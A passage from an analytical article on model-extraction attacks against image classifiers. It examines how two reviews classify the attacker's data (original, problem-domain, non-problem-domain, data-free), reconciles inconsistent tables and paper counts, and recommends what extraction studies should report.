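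After six rounds of adding altered copies, the substitute that started from test images was 81.20% accurate, while the one that started from drawn digits was 67.00% accurate. Some of this difference may come from the larger set of test images, which also led to 50% more queries. Even so, grouping both attacks in one category could hide a difference of 14 points.

Papernot and colleagues mainly wanted to fool the target, and by that measure the difference was smaller. At the same strength of alteration, the target misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples prepared on the first substitute and 78.72% of those prepared on the second. The attacker's goal can therefore affect how much the distinction between original and PD data matters.

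*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), by Jagielski and colleagues, also has an uncertain category. It includes attacks that train a substitute and one that recovers a network directly. The direct attack produced a copy that agreed with its target on every test example. That 100% fidelity should not be compared with scores from substitute training, the only method the 24 groups cover.

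The next table classifies the attacks in eight papers under three sets of rules. In the first two category columns, real data counts if it is used at any stage of the attack. The last column follows the August review, which uses the distribution definition and counts only the data used to train the substitute.

| Attack and its real data | Training-set definition | Distribution definition | August review's rules |
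|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, MNIST test images | PD | Original | Original |
| Papernot and colleagues, drawn digits | PD | PD | PD |
| Pape and colleagues, the other half of the dataset | PD | Original | Original |
| *ML-Doctor*, 70% of the target's training images | Original | Original | Original |
| *ML-Doctor*, unseen images from the same dataset | PD | Original | Original |
| Jagielski and colleagues | Undetermined | Original, perhaps also NPD | Original, perhaps also NPD |
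| Knockoff Nets, ImageNet | NPD | NPD | NPD |
| GAME, related or unrelated pictures for a generator | PD or NPD | PD or NPD | Data-free if only generated pictures train the substitute |
| *Black-Box Ripper*, unrelated pictures for a generator | NPD | NPD | Data-free |
| MAZE-PD, a few of the target's training images | Original | Original | Data-free if the images train only the generator |

Knockoff Nets, the drawn digits and the attack with 70% of the training images stay in the same category when the rules change. The test images, the half-split and *ML-Doctor*'s unseen images count as either PD or original data, depending on the rule. *Black-Box Ripper* and MAZE-PD switch between a category with real data and the data-free category, and GAME may too. MAZE-PD moves the furthest, from the strongest knowledge in the review's ranking to the weakest.

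These moves also change which papers are grouped together. In the August table, *Copycat CNN* is the only paper that combines PD data with a target that returns labels. Under the training-set definition, Papernot and colleagues and Pape and colleagues would join it, but the three papers' results still couldn't be compared directly. Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers of digits and traffic signs. The other two papers attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers, but *Copycat CNN* reported accuracy and Pape and colleagues reported fidelity.

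### Two placements that don't fit the review's rule

The August review lists *Black-Box Ripper* under NPD data, although its substitute is trained only on generated pictures, which makes the attack data-free by the review's own rule. Oliynyk and colleagues discuss it alongside two other attacks that rely on pre-trained generators, QUDA by Lin and colleagues and an attack by Yang and colleagues that steals, balances and filters a dataset. The review's table lists those two as data-free. Listing *Black-Box Ripper* under NPD would make sense if the review counted real data used at any stage, but then the other two might no longer count as data-free.

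GAME's placement is harder to check. The review lists it under PD and NPD data, and the March table lists it as using a generator, but neither table shows whether real pictures also train the substitute. The review's placement is correct if they do; otherwise, GAME is data-free under the review's rule, like *Black-Box Ripper*.

Moving both attacks would reduce the number of PD papers from 4 to 3 and NPD papers from 18 to 16, and increase the number of data-free papers from 15 to 17. A researcher with a new generator-based attack would then have two more attacks to compare it with, provided that the outputs and architectures matched.

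### Seven papers with different labels in March and August

All 44 papers in the March table are also among the 47 in the August table, so it is possible to check whether their categories changed. For 37 of them, the data types are the same. The other seven include the papers by Papernot and colleagues, Jagielski and colleagues, and Yan and colleagues. The remaining four introduce the following attacks:

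- DRMI, which reduces the size of the attacker's dataset
- ShrewdAttack, which selects pictures by cluster
- D-DAE, which is designed to get past defences
- CloudLeak, which queries commercial services with adversarial examples

| Paper | March 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Original or PD | Original |
| ShrewdAttack | Original and PD | Original |
| D-DAE | Original, PD or NPD | Original or NPD |
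| Yan and colleagues | Original, PD or NPD | Original or NPD |
| Jagielski and colleagues | Original or NPD | Original |
| DRMI | Original or NPD | Original |
| CloudLeak | PD | Original or PD |

Six papers lost a category and another paper gained one. Four of the six lost the problem-domain category, so the number of problem-domain papers fell from 8 to 4 in five months, although the attacks had not changed.

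A change of definition may explain part of this. The March paper cites the team's 2023 survey for its categories, and that survey uses the training-set definition. The August review uses the distribution definition. If some of the PD entries in March referred to unseen parts of the target's dataset, they would count as original data in August. That could explain the entries for ShrewdAttack, D-DAE, CloudLeak and the paper by Yan and colleagues.

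But the March table doesn't follow the survey's definition consistently. It lists the half-split by Pape and colleagues as original data, although their target never trained on the attacker's half. The entry for Papernot and colleagues doesn't fit the explanation either. Their test images and drawn digits count as "Original or PD" under the August review's own distribution definition, so the March entry is the better one by that definition.

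The two papers that lost an NPD entry must have lost it for another reason. The August review may have overlooked an experiment in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, by Jagielski and colleagues. The review's appendix names CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the original datasets, but the paper also describes an attack on a model trained on a billion images. The "NPD" in the March table may refer to the queries in that attack.

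The two papers' rules for mixed data don't explain the missing NPD entries either. The March paper classifies an attack as using original or PD data even if that data makes up less than 5% of the mix. The August review classifies an attack by the type that makes up most of its data, which should, if anything, produce more NPD entries.

Under the 5% rule, the MAZE variant MAZE-PD requires original data, but the March table lists the MAZE paper only under artificial data. That is correct for the main attack but omits the variant, whereas the table lists several other papers under more than one kind of data.

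The rule gives a clearer result for the attack by Papernot and colleagues. It starts with 150 test images and doubles the set six times, which gives 9,600 queries, only 1.6% of them unaltered images. The attack would count as artificial if the majority of queries decided the category. Under the 5% rule it counts as requiring real data, which is reasonable because the attacker can't produce the other 98.4% of the queries without the original images.

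### Is problem-domain data really little studied?

In the March paper, Oliynyk and colleagues call PD data the least explored type. They report that 18% of papers used it, compared with 27% for artificial data, 33% for original data and 49% for NPD data. The percentages add up to more than 100% because some papers used several types.

Some of these figures don't match the paper's own table. Of the 44 earlier papers in the table, 8 used PD data (18%, as published), 15 used original data (34%), 19 used NPD data (43%) and 14 used artificial data (32%). The four published percentages would fit counts of 8, 12, 15 and 22 out of 45 papers, so they may come from an earlier version of the table. PD data has the fewest papers either way, so the mismatch doesn't affect the claim about it.

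The choice of definition matters more. Under the training-set definition, papers that used only unseen images from the target's dataset move from the original data category to the problem-domain data category, and papers that used both seen and unseen images count in both.

Three of the 15 original-data papers in the March table can be checked this way. Papernot et al. and Pape et al. used only images that the target had not trained on, so their papers leave the original category. *ML-Doctor* used both images that the target had trained on and images that it had not, so it stays in that category and also counts as problem-domain. The other 12 are undetermined because the table doesn't record which part of a dataset the attacker used. In the August table, 14 of 17 are undetermined.

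The ranges below cover every possibility for the undetermined papers, from none of them using unseen images to all of them using unseen images and no other data from the target's dataset.

| Type of data | March table, 44 papers | March, training-set definition | August table, 47 papers | August, training-set definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 (34%) | 1–13 (2–30%) | 17 (36%) | 1–15 (2–32%) |
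| PD | 8 (18%) | 10–18 (23–41%) | 4 (9%) | 7–19 (15–40%) |
| NPD | 19 (43%) | 19 (43%) | 18 (38%) | 18 (38%) |
| Artificial or data-free | 14 (32%) | 14 (32%) | 15 (32%) | 15 (32%) |

PD data could therefore be anywhere from the least studied type to one of the most studied. In the March table, eight of the undetermined papers don't already count as PD. If just two of them used only unseen images, the ranking would change, with 12 papers for PD data and 11 for original data.

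All three papers that can be checked used unseen images. This suggests the practice may be common, but three papers are too few to estimate how common.

The claim that PD data is little studied is well supported if PD means a different dataset for the same task, such as CINIC-10 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Only 4 to 8 papers used such data, depending on the table. The claim is not established if PD also includes unseen images from the target's own dataset. This distinction matters in practice because an attacker can download a different dataset of cats and lorries, but may have no way to get more images from the owner's source.

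### What to report

The August review recommends that researchers state the type of the attacker's data, the architectures, the target's outputs and the query budget. They should also say which models were pre-trained and on what data, including any generator. Oliynyk and colleagues want researchers to check whether the attacker's data shares anything with the target's training or test data, even by accident. Removing what is shared can help the experiment simulate the intended attacker more closely.

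Some of the advice is about making scores comparable. Researchers can attack the same target as an earlier paper, or train a new one until it performs about as well. They should also leave a standard test set unchanged and relate the number of queries to the size of the target or its training set.

Naming the datasets would also help with terminology. In the 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues list six other terms for the attacker's data, including "fake dataset", "thief dataset" and "transfer set", none of which indicates where the pictures came from.

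The table below applies this advice to two attacks. The first is the attack by Papernot and colleagues that starts from MNIST test images. The second is one of the CINIC-10 attacks by Oliynyk and colleagues, which uses a ResNet-18 substitute and targets the ResNet-34 trained from scratch.

| Item | Papernot and colleagues, MNIST | Oliynyk and colleagues, CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Target's training data | 50,000 MNIST training images, a tenth of them set aside for validation | Apparently all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images |
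| Source of the queries | 150 MNIST test images and altered copies of them | CINIC-10, split not stated |
| Images shared with the target's training set | None | Not stated; about 10,000 if unfiltered and from the training or validation split |
| Images shared with the test set | 150, removed before testing | Not stated |
| Target's classes covered | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Data behind a generator | No generator | No generator |
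| Target's pre-training | Unknown, because MetaMind controlled the training | None |
| Substitute's pre-training | None | ImageNet, which also supplied seven ninths of CINIC-10 |
| Target's outputs | Labels | Labels |
| Queries | 9,600 | 45,000 for training and 5,000 for validation |
| Training queries per image in the target's dataset | 0.19 | 0.9 |
| Target's accuracy | 94.97% | 93.61% |
| Substitute's accuracy | 81.20% | 89.43% |
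| Substitute's fidelity | Not stated | 89.64% |

The first record has enough information to apply either definition. It also shows that the researchers tested the substitute on 9,850 images instead of the usual 10,000, a difference too small to matter much here.

Based on its description in the March paper, the second attack is a problem-domain (PD) attack. Its record has blanks because the paper doesn't state how much original data the attack used, which would have taken one more sentence.

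When the target is a commercial model with undisclosed training data, researchers should write "unknown" instead of "none" for the entries they can't check.
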